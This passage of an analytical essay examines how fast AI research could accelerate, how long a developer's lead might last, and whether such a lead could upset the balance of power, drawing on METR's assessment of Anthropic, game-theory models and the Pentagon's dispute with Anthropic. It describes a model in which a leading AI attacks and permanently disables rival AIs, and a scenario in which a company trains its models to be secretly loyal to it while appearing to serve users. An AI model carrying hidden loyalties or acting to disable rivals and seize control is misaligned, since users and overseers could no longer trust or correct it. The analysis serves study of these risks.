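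Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Forethought cites work by Epoch AI that compares gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for how much a game-playing AI learns from its training data, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures upwards to include other kinds of progress, such as new capabilities and better tools around a model, and arrived at 1 to 4.

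Eth and Davidson then lowered their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains occurred while researchers were getting more and more chips. AI researchers can propose ideas very quickly, but testing them takes compute. Past researchers could also look for methods that only work with more compute than anyone had used before, and those easy discoveries would run out if the stock of chips were fixed. But more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is fairly likely under these conditions but aren't confident.

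Even the slowing case could upset a balance of power for a while. If software's first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year, compared with sixfold a year in recent estimates. This would happen when AI could already do all the research.

### Ord's case that runaway growth is harder

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of this kind make runaway growth look too easy because they treat improvement as continuous. In practice, somebody has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

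If every generation takes a month, only 12 fit into a year, and 12 finite improvements produce a finite result, however large each one is. Capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if generations shorten quickly enough. If they last one month, then a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many fit into two months. If they last one month, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, and capability is still finite at every date.

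Eth and Davidson had considered this problem and suggest that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If a two-month run becomes 30 times as efficient, the developer could finish it in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten for a larger model. Ord accepts that generations can get much shorter but expects them to reach a minimum length, since improvements to a model's tools may take seconds but improvements to its training take months. He thinks progress would probably accelerate as machines replaced people, settle into fast but steady exponential growth, and finally level off near some limit.

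This disagreement is about how extreme things could get, and Ord does not think a speed-up alone is safe. He notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Faster progress, he writes, also widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all contest more likely. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says that AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion, though he considers one plausible and supports a moratorium on superintelligence.

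The floor on generation time limits how far apart a leader and a follower can get. Once both are improving at the same steady exponential rate, a fixed lead in clock time gives a fixed capability ratio, which could be very large but stops growing. If the leader then hits a limit that better software can't get past, a follower on the same path reaches that limit four months later, and the ratio returns to 1. A lead is therefore most dangerous between the start of the speed-up and the levelling off, and a rival that survives that period may end up equal.

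Ord also explains why neither developer could easily tell which path it was on. Runaway growth depends on how returns behave at every later stage, so measuring *r* over a short stretch can't confirm it or rule it out. Small differences near the dividing line lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are noisy. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would give outsiders an earlier sign of acceleration than benchmark scores would.

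### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether any of this has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

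METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

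METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less.

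Suppose progress in algorithmic efficiency speeds up by the same factor as progress in index scores. If efficiency normally grows sixfold a year, a four-month lead normally makes the leader's algorithms 1.8 times as efficient as the follower's. That ratio rises to 2.3 if research is 1.4 times as fast, and to 3.1 if it is 1.9 times as fast. The full range of METR's estimates gives ratios from 1.9, which is almost normal, to 5.7, which is far below the hundreds that a tenfold speed-up would produce.

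Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, telling METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic thinks it knows things about speeding up research that competitors don't, although the information may turn out to be worth little. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the 80 percent figure or the finding about bottlenecks.

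Outsiders also had trouble seeing the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit one sudden step followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The sustained rise appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors.)

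In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had boosted its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said that the boost might have exceeded two. METR calculated a boost of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A rival government that relied on the public report would have been slightly too reassured about how close Anthropic was to its own warning threshold.

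### Why a doubling needs much faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, explains that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up in individual researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that if training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She rounds this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

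Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, and a company has no extra chips, progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. She means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, which would help much more than giving each one nine new colleagues. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up from their internal models.

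If the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labour, a hundredfold increase in labour makes algorithms improve only ten times as fast, unless the company also gets more chips for experiments. Cotra still takes seriously the possibility that the gains could compound, since better AI makes researchers faster still, and says a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

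Cotra's formula also gives a reason to expect that automation will lengthen the lag of a developer with few chips, even if the lags among companies with similar amounts stay the same. Suppose that American and Chinese compute differ by Parrack's ratio of nine to one, and that both sides have equally good researchers and software. When people do the research, the side with a ninth of the compute improves its algorithms a third as fast, because it has less compute for experiments but as much labour. When AIs do the research, their labour runs on chips too, so the weaker side has a ninth of the labour as well and improves its algorithms only a ninth as fast. This calculation leaves out copying and the advantage a follower has in finding ideas that are still easy for it.

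### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

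On 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, reports that he made the remarks in a Financial Times interview and that he also promised not to remove human oversight entirely.

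The two statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Recursive self-improvement, as the articles use the term, covers AI that helps with code, experiments and debugging while people remain in charge. A lab can rely heavily on such help without its index rising faster than before, particularly if the help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Google was also releasing models often enough that things could have changed in six weeks. And a company has reasons to sound cautious in a risk report and confident in a newspaper interview. The October statement is the more useful evidence because it refers to a measured trend.

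Full automation still looks some way off. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved 15 percent of the technique's gain. This early result covers a single technique, but it is consistent with AI making human researchers much faster without yet being able to replace them, so models of a fully automated loop don't apply to today's companies.

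If Anthropic has sped up and Google has not, Anthropic's lead in months would grow. Suppose they start level and Anthropic progresses 1.9 times as fast for a year. Anthropic would make almost 23 months of progress at the old pace while Google made 12, so Google would need nearly 11 more months to catch up to that point. If capability normally grows sixfold a year, Anthropic's would then be about five times Google's. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are still nearly level, so those two companies seem to have sped up at about the same time.

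## How long must a lead last to break the balance?

A lead breaks a balance of power only if its holder can use it to gain control over the others before they recover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model that contest by comparing three lengths of time. The lag is how far the second AI trails the first. The attack time is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables an undefended rival. The defence time is how long the rival needs to prepare a defence that works.

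Count from the day the leading AI becomes able to act. Its attack is ready once the attack time has passed. The rival can start on a defence only after the lag, so it is safe after the lag plus the defence time. The leader therefore prevails if

*attack time* < *lag* + *defence time*

This rule favours the leader. A rival that builds defences as fast as the leader builds attacks still loses, because it starts later. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, the leader wins even if the rival could defend itself instantly once it started.

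Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each one as a bell curve around an average. They give two cases, with numbers that appear to be in days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | almost certain |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | about 0.3% |

In the case with the 15-day lag, the rival is ready on day 18 and the attack comes on day 30, so the balance nearly always survives. But the 0.3 percent chance of a unipolar outcome depends on how sure we are of the averages. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of three days for the lag and the attack time, and one day for the defence time. If those were three times as large, the chance would be about 18 percent. The result also changes quickly with the lag. With the original standard deviations, 12 more days of lag give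 the leader an even chance of winning, and 18 more give it a chance above 90 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will take less time than both defences and the lag. They put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 92 percent or more for someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days.

The case for quick attacks comes from research on cybersecurity. Suppose a computer system has 100 weak points, and attacker and defender each have the resources to find one. The defender is safe only if both find the same one, which has a 1 percent chance. Defence does better when both sides search harder. If the defender has fixed 99 of the 100 and the attacker has found ten, the attacker has only a 10 percent chance of having found the last one. An efficiency jump hurts the defender because it lets one side search much harder than the other.

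The lag between the first project and the second depends on how many projects there are and how smoothly AI improves. When many projects compete, the gaps between them are small. But if capability grows in unpredictable jumps, the second project may take a long time to match the first one's jump.

### From AI agents to developers

The model describes AI agents that act on their own goals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that it fits a conflict between AIs and humans, which would look more like a conventional war. In the model, one successful attack destroys a rival for good, and one finished defence protects the defender for good. Neither usually happens in war or business.

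The rule is still useful for companies and states if we replace the attack time with the time a leader needs to turn its lead into dominance by any means. For example, a rival that is 120 days behind and needs 30 days to build a defence is safe after 150 days. The balance holds if turning the lead into dominance takes a year, but fails if it takes 90 days.

With the measured lags of roughly four to eight months, a leader would have five to nine months against the same defence. But a secret method can put a rival much further behind. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model about 14 months after OpenAI had the technique, so even a leader that needed a year would have had more than enough time against DeepSeek.

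But a rival may be able to defend itself before it catches up. It can replace vulnerable software or disperse its weapons without a model as good as the leader's, so it can start on the day it learns of the jump. If it learns after 20 days and needs 30 more to finish, the leader has 50 days instead of 150. A leader therefore gains a lot by keeping the jump secret.

The model also ignores how much stronger the leader is. It deals only in time, so the speed of AI progress makes no difference to who wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that makes this doubtful. Two projects are six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a point where progress becomes very fast, and another three to reach superintelligence. The leader has superintelligence in month 12, while the rival's progress becomes very fast only in month 15. The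 lag is still six months, but attacking a much weaker rival would probably take less time than attacking a near-equal, so the attack time should fall when faster research widens the capability ratio. One commenter on the draft of *The polarity problem* also expects more realistic models to favour the leader further, because a leader can use its extra information and resources in ways other than simply attacking or defending.

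A leader that could win may still hold back. In the fuller versions of the model, each AI weighs the gain from winning against the loss from a failed attack. It nearly always attacks if it would lose little by failing, and it tends to defend if it can't tell whether it is ahead. Additional rivals also discourage an attack, because the leader has to beat them all. A leader with a 90 percent chance against each of four rivals would have a 66 percent chance of beating all four, if the contests were independent. AI companies keep unreleased models, so a company with a private breakthrough can't rule out that a competitor has one too.

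### Hacking, factories and weapons

Hacking is probably the fastest way to use a lead, because it needs only the models and chips the leader already has. A company could disrupt a competitor's training run or steal its research within weeks. The damage may not last, because the competitor would keep its staff and most of its chips, and could restore its files and fix the vulnerability. To keep the competitor behind, the attacker would have to find new vulnerabilities faster than the competitor fixed old ones, and avoid the police.

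A leader that needs more hardware has to wait for it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares how long AI would take to improve each of its own inputs. Training a new model takes about three months. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. Building a new chip factory takes years. These delays might all shrink as AI improved the technology.

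Davidson and his co-authors also consider who would hold power in each case. If better software is enough to keep progress accelerating, which they think is about 50 percent likely, power goes to whoever owns the existing chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company. If progress also needs better chips, it depends on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needs many more factories, countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, gain influence. In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then stalls, followed by slower growth in chips and industry. The developer that led the burst would be far ahead but would still need years of construction by others to go further.

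Armies also need time to make use of an AI lead. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time, because no strategy is unbeatable. It also predicts that a military AI would have blind spots that enemies could find, especially when it was new. A leader that rushed its AI into battle to use a short lead would fight when those blind spots were at their worst.

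### Nuclear forces

A state whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can threaten devastating retaliation however far behind it is in AI. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace call this the main limit on what an AI leader could achieve. As an example, Winter-Levy says the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters Russia considers vital, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior.

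An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all the enemy's weapons at once, cutting the links between leaders and their forces, or shooting down the missiles. AI might help with each. But submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so the attacker has to sink them all. With a 95 percent chance of sinking each of ten submarines, it would have only a 60 percent chance of sinking all ten.

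Rivals can also make the search harder without advanced AI. They can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, hide missile trucks under netting, build decoy trucks, or drive the real ones faster. A state could start these defences before it caught up. An attacker also could not test a first strike beforehand, so its leaders would have to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on a prediction. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider a cyberattack on command networks the most plausible route, but nobody can rehearse that against the real target either.

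*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* takes the opposite view. It argues that the gap between nations could grow until one of them could disable the others' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with little retaliation. It also calls it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive strategic advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself. The American nuclear monopoly is some evidence against this second claim. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Winter-Levy attributes this to American leaders' fear of another war and their concern about what the public would accept. But the early American arsenal was small, so it may not have been decisive.

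Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Covering the ocean in sensors or building a large missile defence would take years and be visible to satellites. Software that finds submarines or missile trucks in data a state already collects could improve without anyone outside noticing. An efficiency jump would help most with the software, so rivals might not know they had to respond. Winter-Levy still expects delays inside the leading state, which would have to test the system, persuade its leaders to trust it and change its military plans.

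A state's nuclear forces make it much slower and riskier to dominate that state by force, but they don't protect countries without nuclear weapons or companies whose competitors have made a breakthrough.

### Dominance without force

Some ways of gaining control involve no attack for rivals to defend against. *Extreme power concentration* by Hadshar describes a company or country that outgrows everyone else. With a temporary monopoly on the best AI, it might earn trillions of dollars a year, and if it kept growing faster than the rest of the world for long enough, it would end up with almost everything.

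At present rates this would take years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year, extrapolated from recent sales, which is less than a tenth of a percent of world output. If a company of that size tripled its revenue every year while the rest of the world's output stayed constant, it would need more than six years to match everyone else combined. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026) cites a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply.

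Market leads also change hands quickly. Figures in *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) imply that OpenAI had more than twice Anthropic's revenue at the start of 2026. By August, Anthropic was reportedly at $65 billion a year and OpenAI a little over $40 billion. Customers who can switch that fast will flock to a company that makes a sudden gain, and will leave again once a competitor has a better model.

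Influence over a government may last longer. Hadshar suggests that a company could train its models to be secretly loyal to it while they appeared to serve their users. If government departments and armies used those models, the company would have influence inside them, and later models might be loyal too. Outsiders would find this loyalty hard to detect if the company's AI was much better than theirs, as it would be after an efficiency jump. The company could complete its takeover after competitors caught up, as long as it got its models into use while they were the best available. But customers could replace the models if they discovered the loyalty.

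Hadshar also expects governments to depend more on AI companies for taxes as AI replaces workers. Democracies now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people pay more tax. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, that reason would disappear. The change would be slow and would favour the whole industry before it favoured any one company.

### Rivals and suppliers

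Competitors could respond to a jump by pooling their compute. In the earlier example, where a fivefold gain takes the smallest of three developers to 100 units of effective compute, the larger rival needs nearly eight months to catch up alone. Together the two rivals have 80 units and would need about two and a half months, which would leave the leader time for only the fastest methods of breaking the balance.

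To merge, the rivals would first have to know about the jump. They would then have to agree on who was in charge, get past competition law and make their data centres work together. If that took six months, they would catch up only about a month and a half sooner than the larger rival would alone.

Suppliers of computing power look like a strong check on AI companies because the companies owe them so much. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about 11 years of revenue at the October rate. A company would have to stop work at once if its supplier switched off its rented chips.

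But the suppliers gain from the leader's success. Ehsan notes that Amazon and Alphabet both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic. Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind, so it has reasons both to help Anthropic and to hold it back. A supplier may also be unaware that a customer has made a breakthrough. Chip makers have even less influence over a sudden gain in software, because the leader can use the chips it already has. They could slow the leader only once it needed new ones.

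### What a state can do to a company

The strongest check on a leading company is its own government, and the United States used its power against Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop the restrictions. He threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products,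 and Hegseth barred military contractors from all commercial activity with the company. Some agencies stopped using Claude the same day, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 25 September, however, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared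 Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. That fear is a milder version of Hadshar's worry about secret loyalties.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that openly and honestly enforcing a contract's restrictions was not the kind of risk the law meant (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

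Anthropic kept growing despite the designation, and its annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion ten months later. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it thought the financial harm to one company was relatively contained. The court seems to have been right, because demand from other customers far outweighed the loss of the Pentagon's business.

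Hegseth's ban on contractors could have done much more, because read literally it covered cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic and also sell to the Pentagon. Enforcing such a ban could cut off most of a company's compute within days, before almost any of the routes to dominance could succeed.

The government, though, wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI and was not trying to preserve a balance among AI companies. It could be harsh because it had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. That threat would be much weaker if one company were far ahead of the rest.

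A sign of this came in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and the court's order cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Less than two months earlier, the president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. So a state's power over a company may be weakest after an efficiency jump, when other companies can no longer take that company's place.

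### If the state sides with the leader

A government that can't replace the leading company may work with it instead. Hadshar describes a fictional scenario in which a company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029 while its competitors, some of them in China, are only months behind. The American government, afraid of losing to China, puts all the country's AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex uses its early lead to get three of the nine seats and to supply the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's models forecast economic collapse, and the proposal fails.

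Apex's technical lead lasts a few months, and its rise takes six years. Under the lag, attack and defence rule, Apex should have failed, because competitors had years to respond. It succeeds because it uses the lead to secure a position that it keeps after the others catch up. A lead therefore has to last only long enough to secure such a position, which can take much less time than dominating. The story is fiction, but nothing in it requires a weapon or an attack.

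A leader with the state on its side would already have an army, intelligence services and the power to make laws. Its domestic competitors would depend on courts and elections, which are slow. Agencies began to obey the orders against Anthropic within hours, but the California court took six months to strike them down. A state could instead use its place inside the company to slow it down or make it share its method with competitors. That would restore the balance at home, but only if officials wanted a balance and understood what the company was doing.

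Sharing the method among American developers would widen the country's lead over China in effective compute. Competition among those developers would then do little for China, which would have to rely on its nuclear forces and on catching up before the United States found a way to neutralize them. If Washington took over the leading American developer, Chinese leaders would also have trouble telling whether it meant to restrain the company or use it.

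## When do shifts in power lead rivals to strike first?

A state that expects a rival to become much stronger may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Scholars of international relations call this preventive war. Preventive action also includes sabotage and other uses of force short of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Such wars are puzzling because fighting is expensive, and the two sides could instead agree on roughly the division that a war would produce and share the savings.

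### The commitment problem

Suppose two states, D and R, dispute a territory worth 1 to each. D would win a war today with probability 0.5, but R is growing, and D's chance of winning will soon fall to 0.2. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins.

If D fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If it waits, R could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so R won't accept less than that in any later settlement. That leaves at most 0.3 for D, so D fights now. Both states would have done better with a permanent split of 0.45 for D and 0.55 for R, because each expects only 0.4 from a war today.

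R would gladly sign that agreement, but D has no reason to rely on it. Once R has grown, it can demand 0.7, and no authority above the two states can make it keep its word. This is called the commitment problem, in which a rising actor cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

If D's chance of winning falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and war costs the two sides *c*_D and *c*_R, then D fights when *p*₁ − *c*_D is more than *p*₂ + *c*_R. Rearranged, that is

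*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*_D + *c*_R

so the shift in power has to exceed the combined costs of war. In the example the shift is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. If D's chance fell only to 0.35, R could leave it as much as 0.45, and D would prefer that to fighting.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in coups, civil wars and preventive attacks. Somebody is strong for the moment, can use force to lock in a share, and knows the advantage won't last. He measures the cost of war as the fraction *d* of the prize that fighting destroys. For patient leaders his condition is

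Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the shift. If war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, the shift has to exceed 0.25. In Fearon's version, war costs a fixed amount once and the winner keeps the territory for good. The cost then becomes negligible to a patient leader, and almost any lasting shift is enough. So the size of shift that two states can live with depends on how lasting the damage from a war would be.

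The speed of a shift matters as well as its size, because a slow shift gives R time to compensate D. Suppose D values each year's benefits 5 percent less than those of the year before, and R lets D have the whole territory until the shift arrives. D then prefers peace if the shift is more than about three years away. If the shift is only a month away, owning everything until then does almost nothing to make up for all the later years at 0.3. An efficiency jump would leave little time for this kind of compensation.

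In the example, both states know how strong they are and what the other wants, and neither is especially aggressive. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can back up larger demands, and need not fear an attack. American leaders went to war over Kuwait in 1991 because they feared the bargaining power of a country that might control much of the world's oil, not because they expected Iraq to invade the United States. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that suddenly becomes more efficient can't reassure its rivals just by convincing them that it means well, because they will also care about what it could demand.

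Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, and that might break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russian leaders could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. But German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way. Fearon concludes that fear of decline probably did not cause the war alone, though it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

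Rivals may also strike first when whoever attacks first has a large advantage. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage is also a shift in power, because a state that negotiates today gives its rival the chance to strike first tomorrow. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, two equal and patient states can't keep the peace once each would win more than 62.5 percent of the wars it started. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to cause a war, since Europe's armies had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. Hacking might give the first attacker a larger advantage than those armies had, if an intrusion could cripple the victim's ability to retaliate.

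The mechanism also applies inside a country. The American government could replace Anthropic in 2026, but if officials expected a company to become irreplaceable within months, they would have a motive to seize or restrain it first. The company's promise to behave well would be as hard to rely on as state R's.

### Jumps by the leader and jumps by a follower

Fearon and Powell's model is about changes in power. It doesn't show whether an equal or unequal distribution is safer, and older theories contradict each other on this.

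According to balance-of-power theory, rough equality restrains states because an aggressor that faces equals can't expect an easy victory. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that, with no world government to protect them, states arm and form alliances against whoever threatens to dominate. He considered a world with two great powers more stable than one with several, because with several it is harder to predict who will side with whom.

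According to power-transition theory, rivals are most likely to fight when they are about equal in power. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A.F.K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued that peace is most secure when one country is far ahead, because the others can't win a war and the leader doesn't need one. War becomes more likely when a country that dislikes the existing order overtakes the leader. Organski and Kugler compared the great powers' economies from the late nineteenth century onwards and found that major wars happened only when one contender was overtaking another, and then only about half the time.

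Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that dominant states start major wars when they expect a deep and lasting decline. In his account, if there are several great powers, a declining state will attack only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others, since it may end up fighting all of them. If there are only two, it may attack even when it is no stronger than its rival.

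| Theory | The strongest actor makes the jump | A weaker actor makes the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Dangerous, because the others can no longer restrain it | Calming, if it brings the weaker actor closer to parity |
| Organski and Kugler | Calming, because the gap widens | Dangerous, if a dissatisfied actor overtakes the leader |
| Copeland | Fairly safe, unless a rival is nearly as strong | Dangerous, because the declining leader has the means to strike |
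| Fearon and Powell | Dangerous only if a rival still has a lot to lose | Dangerous if the leader's loss exceeds the costs of striking |

The last row holds because a state can't lose more than it has. A state with a 0.15 chance of winning a war today can't decline by more than 0.15, which is less than the combined costs of 0.2 in the example, so it won't fight however large the leader's jump is. A state with a 0.9 chance can decline by much more than 0.2. A jump by the strongest actor is therefore more likely than a jump by a weaker one to end in domination without a fight, and less likely to provoke an attack.

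At Parrack's ratio, a ninefold gain in algorithmic efficiency that China kept private would bring it level with the United States in effective compute. Waltz's reasoning implies that this would be a better balance, while Organski and Kugler's implies that the dangerous period would be starting. Copeland's theory suggests that the United States would be more likely than China to strike first, because its leaders would be facing decline.

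Compute is not the same as the chance of winning a war, however, and both countries have nuclear weapons. If a war would make each side lose more than half the value of what was at stake, their combined losses would exceed the whole stake, and no shift in power could justify it. Sabotage would probably cause much smaller losses. If each side lost only 0.01 of the stake, a shift of just over 0.02 would be enough, provided that sabotage settled the matter as winning a war would. In practice it would probably only postpone the shift, and so gain less. MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, relies on sabotage causing smaller losses than war.

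### Rises that rivals can't see

In Fearon's example, power shifts on its own, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. The outcome then depends on whether rivals can see the investment before it increases that state's power.

Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if rivals can clearly see a state's investment in a decisive weapon. The state doesn't start building because it would be attacked before it finished. If rivals can't see the investment, a state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it once it's finished. Rivals know this, so they may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which overthrew a government that turned out to have no active nuclear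 weapons programme.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that D and R currently share the territory equally and D thinks there is a probability *q* that R is secretly about to become stronger. If D waits, it keeps its 0.5 if R is not about to become stronger and ends up with 0.3 if R is. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.2*q* on average, and fighting is worth 0.4, so D attacks if *q* is above 50 percent.

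If each side loses only 0.02 in a war, fighting is worth 0.48 and a rising R will leave D with 0.22. D then attacks if *q* is above about 7 percent. The less D loses by fighting, the more often it will attack a rival that was doing nothing. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that more effective preventive wars make attacks on innocent states more likely. In disputes over AI, governments may launch cyberattacks on weak evidence, because they would lose less than in a war.

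A government could see a rival's new data centre being built and threaten it before it opened, but a better training method would be hidden. A developer also can't schedule a discovery the way a state schedules a weapons programme. The threat of an attack might deter a company from building a data centre, but it is hard to see how it would deter researchers from having an idea.

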